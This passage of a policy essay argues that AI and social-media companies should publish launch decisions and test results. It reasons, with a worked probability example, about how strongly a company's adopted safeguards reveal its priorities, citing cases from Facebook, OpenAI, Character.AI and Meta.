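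The last rule is to publish launch decisions. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to disclose the metrics they use to judge product teams, and a chatbot developer could also publish the test results and objections for each major release. The best example so far is OpenAI's account of what went wrong with HH, in which it disclosed that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI wrote it after a public failure, when silence would have hurt the company. Routine publication would also cover launches that nobody complained about, but lawyers may resist it because the New Mexico verdicts show how expensive an inaccurate public statement can be.

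### What adopting a safeguard proves

Companies often cite the safeguards they have adopted as evidence of their priorities. The strength of that evidence depends on how much use the company gave up for each safeguard. Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to give up a noticeable amount of use for safety. If the developer adopts a safeguard that doesn't reduce use, the outsider learns almost nothing, because both kinds of developer would do that. Now suppose a test shows that a safeguard reduces return visits, and the developer keeps it anyway. If 60% of willing developers would keep it and only 10% of unwilling ones would, the probability that this developer is willing rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

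By this standard, several decisions that look responsible are weak evidence of a company's priorities. When Facebook reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, activity did not fall, and when OpenAI gave ChatGPT summaries of safety-related context, users did not mind. Both measures may still have helped people a great deal. A developer that looks hard for safeguards that don't reduce engagement will protect more people than one that looks only for safeguards that do.

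Character.AI's ban on chats for under-18s is stronger evidence because it cut existing use, though the company acted under outside pressure and the size of the loss is unknown. As far as is known, no developer discussed here has published a test showing that a safeguard reduced use and then kept that safeguard for a year.

A measured loss of use doesn't by itself show what a company prioritizes. The company may keep a safeguard because it expects use to recover, as happened after Facebook and YouTube demoted low-quality content. It may also have no choice, as with Meta's two-hour limit, which will probably reduce teenage use but is required by a court judgment. Meta would reveal more about its priorities if it introduced the limit in countries where no court or government had asked for it, or kept it after the obligation expires in ten years.
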